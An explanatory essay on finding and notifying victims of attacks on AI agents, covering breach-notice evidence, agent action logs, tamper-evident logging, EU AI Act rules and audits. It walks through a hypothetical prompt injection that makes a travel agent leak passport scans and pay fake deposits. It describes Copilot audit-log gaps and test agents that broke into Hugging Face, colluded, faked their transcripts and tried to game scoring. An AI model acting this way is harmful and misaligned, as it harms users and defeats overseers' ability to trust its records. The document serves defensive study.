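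In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) emailed thousands of network operators about security problems on their networks, randomly varied the message and the recipient, and scanned the networks for several weeks to see who fixed anything. Emails worked best when they went directly to the network's listed contact and included the technical details. Going through national response teams worked less well. Even with the best approach, most operators did nothing, and reminders didn't help.

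Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, studied why such warnings fail by notifying the operators of more than 24,000 vulnerable web domains. Spam filters stopped some messages, some recipients didn't trust a stranger's email, and others believed the warning but didn't fix the problem. Telephone calls and social media weren't clearly better.

These experiments give firmer evidence about cause and effect than the comparisons between states, because the researchers controlled who got a warning and then checked the machines directly. However, the warnings came from academics the operators didn't know, and a deployer may pay more attention to its own supplier. Cline apparently left Adnan Khan's private warnings unanswered for 39 days, which fits the general pattern well.

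### How many owners respond to a recall

Success is easier to measure for recalls than for breach notices, because the manufacturer can count the products it has repaired or taken back. The US Government Accountability Office (2011), in *Auto Safety*, found that owners brought in an average of about 65% of recalled vehicles between 2000 and 2008. Owners of newer cars respond more often because they are easier to find and many visit a dealer anyway.

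The rate is far lower for consumer products. At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that consumers returned about 6% of recalled products or had them repaired. The overall rate was around 65%, mostly because shops and distributors can pull unsold stock. The overall rate can therefore be high even when most of the dangerous products people have bought stay in their homes.

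The Commission has found that recalls work much better when the company contacts buyers directly than when it relies on a press release. Car makers can do this because every vehicle has a registered owner, but the maker of a toaster often doesn't know who bought it. Contact details probably don't explain the whole difference, because companies that keep customer lists may differ in other ways, and people take more trouble over a car than a toaster. If someone throws a toaster away without telling anyone, that also counts as a failure, although the danger is gone.

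The travel company has Ana's address, so it could contact her directly, as the car maker could with its customers. It would not know how to reach her sister unless it searched the agent's records, which leaves it in much the same position as the toaster maker.

### Too many notices or too few

Companies sometimes argue that people who get too many warnings will ignore the important ones, and some evidence supports this. Among identity theft victims in an FTC survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% had ignored a breach notice. In a 2014 survey described by Zou, Danino and colleagues, 32% said they ignore such notices and do nothing. Romanosky and colleagues also saw hints that the effect of a new law faded after about a year, perhaps because people got used to the letters. Kesari's increase of 4.91% where companies must disclose even low-risk breaches would also be consistent with the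 argument.

None of this shows that earlier notices made people ignore later ones. No experiment seems to have tested this by sending some people many notices and others few before a serious breach. People may instead ignore a letter because it is badly written, because it asks for something tedious, or because they trust their bank to refund them. Kesari's increase could reflect more complaints as well as more theft, although the study finds little evidence that more complaints explain it.

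The surveys also suggest that breach letters alone aren't overwhelming people. Between 12% and 26% of adults remember receiving one in a year, so most people aren't getting them every month. Being unaware of a breach seems to be a more common problem than receiving too many letters.

Nondisclosure is harder to study because nobody can survey people about an incident a company kept secret, so the evidence of its harm is only indirect. Romanosky and colleagues cite an industry estimate that losses are 21% lower when victims detect identity theft within a week. Faster detection may not explain the whole difference, because some frauds are both larger and harder to detect.

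Alkarmi and colleagues found that identity theft rose one to two months after very large breaches, so a letter that arrives within two or three weeks could still come before much of the harm. Meta's formal notice came 63 days after the first Instagram takeovers, which would have been too late to do so.

On balance, fatigue is a good reason not to write to a million people about a flaw that nobody exploited and that they can do nothing about, but a poor reason to keep quiet when an attacker has used someone's agent and that person has something specific to undo. It hardly applies to regulators, whose job is to read reports and who can ask for less detail if they get too much.

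### Passwords, sent emails and poisoned memory

The breach studies apply most directly to Ana's passport scan. A criminal can use it for identity theft much as if it had leaked from a database, though probably wouldn't do so the same day. Kesari's results suggest telling institutions as well as Ana, so the travel company might help her more by alerting whoever can flag the passport number than by sending her a longer letter.

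Stolen credentials are similar to leaked passwords, but a company can often revoke them without waiting for the user. Salesloft and Salesforce stopped the attacks on Salesforce data by revoking Drift's tokens for everyone. Because few people act on notices, a deployer should revoke stolen credentials itself wherever it can and ask users to do only what it can't.

The forwarding rule in Ana's mailbox may be one of those. Deleting it takes about as much work as changing a password, so the password experiment is a reasonable guide. Clear instructions would probably help, but quite a few people still wouldn't delete the rule. A mail provider could test this by randomly assigning users different versions of a notice and counting how many rules they delete. Meta could run a similar test on hijacked accounts, since it can see whether the owners secure them.

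There is much less evidence about emails that the agent has already sent. Ana can't take back the link, so her colleagues have to act, perhaps within an hour. The breach studies measured complaints over months or years, and the flaw warnings went to people responsible for a system. None of these studies tested an urgent warning to strangers about a message that seems to come from a friend. Stock and colleagues' experience suggests that Ana's colleagues may mistake the warning itself for a scam.

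When an agent's memory has been poisoned, even a perfectly written notice may achieve nothing if Ana can't see or edit what her agent has stored. The developer has to remove the planted instructions, and on a hosted service it can do this without needing 65% of the owners to bring their agents in. But the repair won't show what the agent did while the instructions were there. If the agent paid a false supplier in March and the developer cleaned its memory in May, someone still needs to tell Ana about the payment.

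## Whether agent action logs make the harm measurable

If planted instructions lead an agent to pay a fake supplier, the company has to look for the payment in the agent's action log. A good log can show fairly precisely whose accounts the agent misused, but not everything those people lost. Many logs also have gaps, and the company that keeps the log may itself be at fault.

### What a useful log holds

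Investigators need to know what text the model's context contained at each step and where that text came from. A planted instruction looks like any other text until someone sees that it came from a hotel page and not from Ana. The page's web address isn't enough, because the attacker may have since removed the instruction from the page. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want the log to identify the version of each outside source, or to include a copy if the source has no version number.

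For each tool call, the log should record the tool's name, the arguments (such as an email's recipient and attachment) and the result. Without the arguments, an entry for a sent email could refer to Ana's booking confirmation or her stolen passport scans. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a draft internet standard on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for audit records but omits the arguments. A company that logged only those fields could count the agent's emails but couldn't work out which colleagues to warn.

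Action logs need separate entries for writes to the agent's memory. If the agent saved a fraudulent payment address in March and used it in May, the log for the May session shows an ordinary payment to a saved supplier. Only a record of the March write and what the agent was reading at the time connects the payment to the attack.

The log should also show whose identity the agent used and who gave it the task, which may have been another agent. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that stores the requesting agent's identity and a pointer to the matching entry in that agent's own log. Investigators can then follow a request from one company to the next.

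Approvals are easy to record badly. Zhao describes an invented firm whose agent logs that a user clicked to confirm an email, while the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. The click shows only that something happened in the chat window under the user's account. If Ana's bank argued that she had approved the fake deposit, the agent's own log of her confirmation would be weak evidence.

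Researchers disagree about whether to keep the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Pustozerova and colleagues would save all of it. Ezell and colleagues also want it available to investigators, since it may show when a web page diverted the agent, but they caution that it doesn't always match what produced the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can expose private information, and model providers may forbid customers to log it. Reasoning text can help explain why an agent obeyed an attacker, but it's less important for finding victims, because Ana's passport scans left her mailbox regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand.

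### Exposure, action and loss

A published count of victims can refer to people who were exposed, people who were acted upon, or people who suffered a loss. People are exposed if the attack could have reached them, for example because their agent opened the poisoned page. They are acted upon if the agent then did something to them or their data, such as sending their files to a stranger or emailing them a malicious link. Loss is the money and time this took from them and the distress it caused.

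The 700 organisations reported in the Drift case were those potentially exposed. Meta's figure of 20,225 was closer to a count of people intruders had acted against, because Meta tried to include only accounts that an intruder had probably entered. Neither company published an estimate of the loss.

### A worked count of victims

Suppose the hotel page carried its planted instructions for two weeks, during which the travel company's agent ran 200,000 sessions. Logs survive for 180,000 of them, but a storage fault destroyed the logs for the other 20,000. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that no customer has sessions in both groups.

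The company also routes every outgoing email and payment through a separate gateway, which records the customer, session and time, but not the recipient. Its records show that the agent sent an email or a payment in 1,500 of the sessions without logs. All these numbers are invented.

| | Sessions with logs | Sessions without logs |
|---|---|---|
| Total over the two weeks | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Agent opened the poisoned page | 3,600 | 0 to 20,000 |
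| Agent then sent an email or payment | 1,150 | 0 to 1,500 |
| Customer had not asked for it | 900 | 0 to 1,500 |
| Distinct customers behind those sessions | 800 | 0 to 1,200 |

Raw session counts can overstate the harm. Of the 1,150 logged sessions in which the agent opened the page and then sent something, 250 were ordinary bookings and confirmations. The remaining 900 belong to 800 customers because some used the agent more than once.

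The lower bound is therefore 800 customers, assuming that none of the missing sessions involved an attack. The upper bound is 2,000, assuming that every email and payment in those sessions was malicious. Without the gateway, the company would have to allow for an attack in all 20,000 missing sessions. If those sessions belonged to 16,000 customers, the upper bound would be 16,800.

The company could also estimate a number between the bounds. The attack succeeded in 900 of the 180,000 logged sessions, or 0.5%. At the same rate, it would have succeeded in 100 of the missing sessions, which suggests about 90 more affected customers and a total of 890. This is a reasonable guess if the storage fault erased sessions at random, but it could be far too low if the attacker deleted the logs, since he would have had most reason to delete the sessions he had used.

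The number of customers exposed is larger. If the 3,600 logged sessions that opened the page belong to 3,000 customers, at least that many were exposed. All 16,000 customers with missing logs may have been exposed too, because the gateway doesn't record which pages the agent read, so the total is between 3,000 and 19,000.

People outside the customer list are the hardest to count. Suppose that in the logged sessions the agent sent the malicious link to 4,800 people who, like Ana's colleagues, had never used the service. If the mail tool allows up to 50 recipients per session, the 1,500 missing sessions could add up to 75,000 more. The total would then be between 4,800 and 79,800, a range almost useless for planning. If the gateway had also recorded each message's recipient, the company could have removed most of the uncertainty by searching for the attacker's address and for messages to unfamiliar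 people.

Ana's sister isn't counted in any of these numbers. She wasn't a customer and received no email, and her name appears only inside a stolen attachment. To find people like her, someone would have to open copies of the stolen files, which would further invade the customers' privacy.

Even the upper bounds cover only one page and two weeks. The attacker may have poisoned a second page that nobody has found, or planted something in an agent's memory that takes effect after the hotel page has been cleaned.

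### From actions to losses

The log can also show how much customers paid. If the agent paid 500 fake deposits of €90 each, the total is €45,000. Customers may lose less than that, because banks may refund some of the payments and the travel company others.

The log doesn't even contain a starting figure for the harm from the stolen passport scans, because it ends when the files leave Ana's mailbox. The thief may open an account in her name next year, sell the scans to someone else or never look at them. The log also doesn't record the afternoon she spends replacing her passport, or how she feels about a stranger reading her mail. Anyone measuring the harm would have to get that information from banks, police reports and the victims, as Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu got theirs from a crime survey.

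### A theft on a public ledger

Measuring the loss is much easier when an attacker steals cryptocurrency. Suppose someone tricks a trading agent into sending him 20 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. A public ledger records the time and amount of every ether transfer, along with the addresses of the sender and receiver. Anyone can add up what left the agent's wallet, including a victim who doesn't trust the company that runs the agent.

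The ledger includes every transfer the agent makes, because a transfer takes place by being written to the ledger. An email leaves Ana's mailbox whether or not anyone logs it, so an action log can be incomplete.

Even with a ledger record of the transfer, some questions about the harm remain. The transfer carries the agent's valid signature, so the ledger can't show whether it was a theft or a bad trade. If the company pooled its customers' money in one wallet, only its own books show whose money the thief took. The loss in euros depends on which moment's exchange rate is used. The ledger also doesn't record any documents or messages the attacker stole at the same time.

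Ana's bank statement is a partial equivalent of a public ledger, since her bank keeps it independently of the travel company and it shows the amount of the fake deposit. But bank statements are private, so an investigator would have to obtain 500 of them from many banks to reconstruct what they could read from a public ledger in a few minutes.

### Short retention, unclear events and scattered records

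A company may have already deleted the logs it needs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for no storage. A deployer can keep its own logs for longer, but 30 days is short if it relies on the model provider's logs. Meta officially discovered the Instagram takeovers 44 days after they began, so a company with 30 days of logs would have lost the first two weeks of such an attack.

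Detecting slow attacks on an agent's memory requires keeping logs even longer. An attacker can plant small false facts over several months, none of which looks alarming alone. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months of logs may be too short to catch such an attack. Anthropic did not find the January incident in its own tests until August, when a six-month log could already have expired. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. This is a sensible compromise, and it would cover Ana's agent.

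A surviving log may still be hard to interpret. Some agents use websites as a person does, by moving a pointer and clicking. Their logs may record where on the screen the agent clicked, but not whether that click approved a payment or closed an advertisement. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the "semantic gap" and consider it an open research problem. Saving a screenshot from each step would help, but it would also store much more of what was on Ana's screen.

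The records are also spread over several companies. The travel company has the customer's request, the developer may have the tool calls, and the model provider may have the model's inputs and outputs. Ana's mail provider knows when the forwarding rule appeared. These companies' clocks may be out of sync, and a difference of a few seconds can make it unclear whether the agent read the hotel page before or after it opened her mailbox. In the Drift case, customers had to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the attackers had run.

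Some facts may not be in anyone's log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a web browser and records what appears on screen. The record of one session may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 customers can check an audit log to see who opened which files. When Copilot summarises a file for someone, it should add an entry to the log. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software startup, noticed that it sometimes didn't. He could prevent the entry by asking Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it.

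Korman found the gap by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, according to *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, published by his company, Pistachio. The same gap could therefore have appeared unintentionally at any customer where people asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it. An employee about to join a competitor could also have used it deliberately, and planted instructions could presumably have told Copilot to leave out the link.

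Korman reported the problem the day he found it, and Microsoft finished fixing it six weeks later, on 17 August. Microsoft told him it would not issue a CVE because it would install the fix automatically and customers didn't need to do anything. On a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to disclose the problem at all. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had informed neither the affected customers nor the public, and had known of the flaw for months. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

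Microsoft had given EchoLeak a CVE that same summer, although customers had nothing to install for it either. It apparently treated the logging gap differently because it rated the gap "important" but not "critical". Korman accepts that this decision was consistent with Microsoft's policy, but he has good reason to think the policy is wrong, because the repair fixed future entries and couldn't restore the missing ones. A customer who investigates a leak from that July will find no entry for a file and may conclude that nobody opened it. So although customers had nothing to install, they did need to stop relying on the log for that period.

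No one has shown that an attacker exploited the flaw. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) labels it an incident but describes no specific harm. The lack of known victims is weak reassurance, because the flaw removed the evidence that would have identified any.

Copilot Studio, a related Microsoft product that companies use to build their own agents, had a similar problem soon afterwards. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) lists four kinds of administrative change that left no log entry in late August and September 2025. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations and published the changed version. They could then have extracted the agent's data by questioning it anonymously, and the company's security team would have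 had no record of any of it.

Microsoft repaired the logging by early October, but in November Datadog found that two of the four changes were again missing from the log. A company that tested its logs once in October would have wrongly concluded that they were reliable. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem, while Datadog still observed it. Datadog sells monitoring software and so benefits from such findings, but it published its test procedure and a dated account of the exchange.

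### When the party at fault holds the only record

A complete log is of little use to victims if nobody reads it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns about unread logs, citing the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's test agents. In both cases, the company whose agents caused the harm held the main record, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. The firm advises companies to decide in advance who reviews logs and what triggers a review, and to include a duty to report such incidents in their contracts with suppliers.

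Contracts can't protect people like Ana's sister, who has no contract with the travel company. She depends on the company to look for evidence that its agent harmed her and to describe that evidence honestly.

Zhao shows why outsiders can't verify such a description from the company's log alone. Suppose the company announces that its agent sent no other passports to strangers, and its log supports this. The log would look the same if the agent had sent one more and the company's software had failed to record it. An auditor who sees only the log therefore can't confirm the announcement and should call the question "undecidable".

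It is much easier to prove from the logs that an attack happened than to prove that there were no other victims. One genuine entry showing Ana's scans going to a stranger proves there was at least one victim. The company can't rule out others with any number of clean entries, unless something outside its control would have recorded those other victims.

Zhao's remedy is a second record kept by a separate system, such as a mail gateway that a different team or company runs. In one of his invented examples, the agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments and the gateway's log contains four. Investigators can't tell from the comparison who sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account, but they know to look into it.

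### Tests of tamper-evident logs

Many proposals for better logs rely on hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters or removes an entry in the middle, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it.

The method works well against tampering after the fact. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to alter, delete, reorder or forge entries in short logs, all of which the check caught. The chain used a secret key that the simulated attacker didn't have, but a travel company that wanted to rewrite its own log would have the key.

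To deal with this, Bindschaedler and colleagues regularly publish a hash of the latest batch of entries on a public blockchain. The company can't change that hash afterwards, so it can't rewrite the entries without being detected. In their tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. At 50 events per session, the travel company's 200,000 sessions would cost about $230 and take up about 5 gigabytes, so expense isn't a good reason not to do this.

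Publishing hashes doesn't make a log complete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say completeness isn't their goal. Their system also can't guarantee that entries are true once an attacker controls the machine that writes them. With a cheaper log that the operator merely promises not to edit, outsiders also have to trust the operator, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026).

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested records that were false from the start. They modified one harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log. In 14 runs it left out something the model had written, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

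The researchers had also kept a separate record of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of the programs the agent ran. Comparing the two records revealed all 28 falsehoods. In a harder test on new runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

Reading the log carefully was an unreliable way to detect alterations. One AI model detected 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37% of the altered records.

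The separate record also exposed a logging fault that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its log. When the model requested several actions at once or made an invalid request, the harness refused and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. Because these calls were refused, omitting them would not have hidden a theft, but the affected logs looked complete, so readers would not have known that anything was missing.

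Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. AI models did this review by reading the source code, and a model from another company reached the same overall result. Deployers may add their own gateway or separate log.

All the tests were coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, so they don't show how well the method would work on an AI travel agent that runs for hours and deals with banks and mailboxes. The comparison also assumes that the operator is honest about the second record. One promising check is to compare that record with the model provider's own copies. The researchers did this for 708 calls to the model, and every copy matched exactly. A victim's lawyer could in principle ask for the same copies, unless the provider has deleted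 them after 30 days or agreed never to store them.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act

European law will require logs for some agents. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6)) must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. These duties have been postponed, and none applies before December 2027.

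The rules probably wouldn't cover Ana's agent, and they leave much unspecified even for the agents they do cover. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces against a database. Those systems must record when someone used them, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no similar list for tool calls, memory or delegation.

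The three articles also don't require a tamper-evident log or a second record outside the company's control. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that records be accurate, complete and safe from unauthorised changes. European and international bodies are still finishing technical standards on logging, which may fill in some of the detail.

A deployer's duty to keep logs covers only those under its control. If it rents a hosted agent, the developer may hold most of the useful entries. The developer will often have its own duty to keep logs under Article 19, but the logging articles give the deployer no right to see them. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists other duties for deployers, including informing providers and authorities of risks and incidents. The logs can support those reports, but the logging rules don't require anyone to search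 them for victims.

### Logging less personal data

A log detailed enough to identify every victim is also an attractive target for thieves. If it holds full copies of what the agent read and sent, anyone who breaks into it gets every victim's documents, such as passport scans. European data protection law requires data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal data than a purpose needs. But the same law also expects companies to be able to detect and document breaches, which can favour keeping more detailed logs.

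AEPD describes logs as a "shadow memory" that can protect privacy or damage it. They let a company trace misuse and discourage abuse by its staff. But a log that records everything users do can become surveillance, and someone may later use it for another purpose, such as training a model. The danger is greatest at a shared service such as a language model, which may collect text from many unrelated tasks. That text could be used to profile the people involved.

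The AEPD suggests that the shared model keep only the origin and type of each request, while each company stores the content it needs in its own log. This arrangement leaves fewer places from which a passport scan can leak, but it also removes the model provider's copy, which was the best independent check in the study by Dai and colleagues. A company could restore some of that protection by giving an outside party hashes of the content, so that the outsider could later confirm a record without having been able to read it.

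Encryption can ease the conflict further. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system in which each entry has its own key, so an investigator can read three entries out of a thousand without getting access to the rest. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) lets a company erase the encrypted content of old entries while keeping their hashes and the record of each decision. The chain can still be verified after the erasure, which is logged as a new entry.

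But a chain that verifies may no longer contain the victims' names. If the travel company erases the content after 30 days and discovers the attack on day 44, it can prove that the agent sent an email on the first day but can't tell who received it. The company would do better to set a separate retention period for each field, as AEPD recommends for different categories of data. It could delete an email's text and attachments fairly soon and keep the recipient, the time, the session and a hash of each attachment for a year or more. Those fields are still personal data and need protection, but they reveal far less than the mailbox did. With them, the company could warn Ana's colleagues months later. If Ana supplied her own copy of a passport scan, the company could also compare the hashes and tell her whether the agent had sent that exact file.

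## Who should audit the logs

Even if the travel company keeps every recipient's address for a year, somebody has to search the records for victims. They have to do this within hours, because Ana's colleagues may be about to open a malicious link. An audit can take weeks and still be worthwhile, since it tests whether the company found everyone and described the incident honestly. The people best able to search quickly are usually the least independent, so different people should probably do the search and the audit.

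### Seven candidates

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and individual firms and authorities vary a good deal.

| Candidate | Access to logs | Independence | Skill | Speed | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own staff | Immediate, for logs the deployer holds | None | Know the customers, may know little about agents | Hours | If management agrees |
| Developer | Immediate, for hosted logs | Low, as its product may be at fault | High | Hours | If management agrees |
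| Forensic firm hired by lawyers | What the client provides | Moderate | High on intrusions, mixed on agents | Days to weeks | Usually none |
| Insurer | What the policyholder provides | Moderate | Usually hires a forensic firm | Days to weeks | Little reason to use it |
| Specialist AI evaluator | What the company agrees to | Depends on the terms | High on agents' behaviour | Weeks | Depends on the terms |
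| Data protection or market authority | Can demand it | High | Uneven | Months | Yes, within secrecy rules |
| Standing investigation board | Can demand it, if the law says so | High | Can build it up over time | A year or more | Yes |

The developer of a hosted agent can see all its customers' sessions, which no deployer can. If a poisoned hotel page reached the agents of thirty travel companies, each company would see only its own part of the attack. But the developer would have a conflict of interest, because it would be looking for evidence against its own product.

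Insurers also see many incidents, and cyber policies often pay for the investigation. However, an insurer may refuse a claim if it finds that the policyholder broke a condition of the policy, so the policyholder has a reason not to be fully open. The insurer also has no obligation to Ana's sister.

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand information, enter premises and carry out audits. Article 21 of the EU AI Act will let authorities request the logs of high-risk systems, which wouldn't normally include a travel-booking AI agent. Most authorities probably haven't had much practice reading agent logs.

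### Card investigators and lawyers' reports

The payment card industry has required outside investigators for years. When a merchant appears to have lost card data, networks such as Visa and Mastercard can require it to hire a forensic firm from an approved list. The merchant pays, but the firm must be independent of it and must report to the card networks and the merchant's bank as well as to the merchant, so the merchant can't hide the findings.

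Those reports mainly help card companies stop fraud and decide who pays for it, and cardholders don't normally see them. Still, the method could work for agents without a new law. A bank or mail provider could let a company's agent into users' accounts only if the company agrees to accept an approved investigator after an attack.

American companies often have an outside lawyer hire the forensic firm so that they can claim legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice and preparations for a lawsuit confidential. After the retailer Target lost card data in 2013, Verizon ran one investigation for the card networks and another for Target's lawyers. A court later let Target withhold most of the material from the lawyers' investigation from people suing it.

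After a 2019 breach that affected about 100 million Americans, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give its forensic report to the customers suing it. The bank had already been paying the firm that wrote the report for similar work, and would have wanted such a report even without a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

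The customers won, but the ruling gave other companies' lawyers a reason to put less in writing. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often told forensic firms to write no report, to leave out recommendations or to keep their conclusions from most of the client's own staff. Interviews can't establish how often this happens, but they show why a victim shouldn't count on a report existing.

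Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so Ana could ask a court for the agent's log, but she would first have to know that she had a reason to sue.

### Boards that investigate and publish

From 2022 the United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and private experts, which published three reviews of major cyber incidents. The last covered an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials on Microsoft's servers. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and that it had published an inaccurate blog post about the probable cause and corrected it only after the board asked repeatedly. A victim or a journalist would have had little chance of getting that correction.

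The board couldn't compel anyone to give it evidence, and some of its private members worked for companies with an interest in the results. It also had no protection from a change of government. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies.

Air accident boards are a stronger model. Under international rules, their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and they don't assign blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence. It lets airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff, who know the aircraft best, but not lawyers or insurers. The board writes the findings itself. US law bars the use of its report in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still use the factual evidence. Engineers may therefore speak more freely than they would to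 someone preparing a lawsuit.

The safety board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month, while the final report often takes more than a year. It also tries to brief victims' families before the public. A board for agents could copy both practices, but it couldn't investigate every poisoned web page. It would have to choose attacks that reached many companies or showed something new, so most victims would have to rely on someone else.

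### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest outside audit of agent logs so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. No outsider had hijacked the agents, but as in an audit of an exploited agent, the company under investigation held nearly all the evidence.

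OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI asked for. They covered which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in May, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the security damage, and how well OpenAI responded.

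OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, and the investigators had to paraphrase some other passages. They could state whether they thought a removal had hidden something important, and they reported that none had, except where they noted otherwise. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

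The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators began with about 80 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. On their second visit, they tested whether these transcripts were enough. They picked messages at random from the board the agents had used to communicate, then searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at about 30%.

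OpenAI then invited them back for a third visit and provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could check. With these, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. The larger set changed the report substantially. They learned only then that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts, in at least 7% of those they reviewed. All the faking they found was small in scale. If the audit had ended after two days as planned, readers of the report wouldn't have known about the faking.

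The travel company's auditor could use the same test. The auditor would take 100 random emails from the company's mail gateway and look for each one in the agent's log. If only 30 were there, the company's count of victims would be far too low.

The investigators reconstructed how some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and how roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They also found that, contrary to a common belief about the motive, the agents had already worked out the test answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could manipulate it.

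The investigators couldn't run the model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They spoke with nine researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that a month earlier, METR had asked for much more access in such cases, with outsiders able to run the models involved and search their training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

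### AI models as log readers

Three people couldn't have read the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

METR warns that these AI readers would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

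The AI readers also made plainer mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the faked transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also judged that they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI.

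This weakness could be worse with an exploited agent, because its log contains the attacker's planted instructions. An AI reader might follow them, or accept the hijacked agent's conclusion that Ana had asked for her passport scans to be sent. Much of the search for victims needs no judgement, because a simple query can list every session that opened the poisoned page and every message sent to the attacker's address. AI readers are most useful for the rest, such as deciding whether a customer had asked for an unusual payment. An auditor could mix in some sessions with known answers to see how often the AI gets them wrong, and have people check a random sample of the other sessions.

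### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the investigation independent. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its own findings, and in a July statement it placed its review under its Safety and Security Committee's oversight. OpenAI had some grounds for the dates it chose. It believed that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the internal software store where the message board later appeared, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July.

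OpenAI also did more than the agreement required. It shared over a thousand transcripts without redactions, invited the investigators back twice and let them run the analysis much faster than ordinary customers could. METR thanked OpenAI and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

Critics concentrated on the terms of the investigation. Kahn (2026) asked in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* why the investigators had only six days, why they couldn't use the main model and why OpenAI hadn't preserved about 10% of the agents' activity. The investigators attribute the missing activity partly to resets of the agents' virtual machines, so it isn't good evidence of a cover-up. Kahn also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

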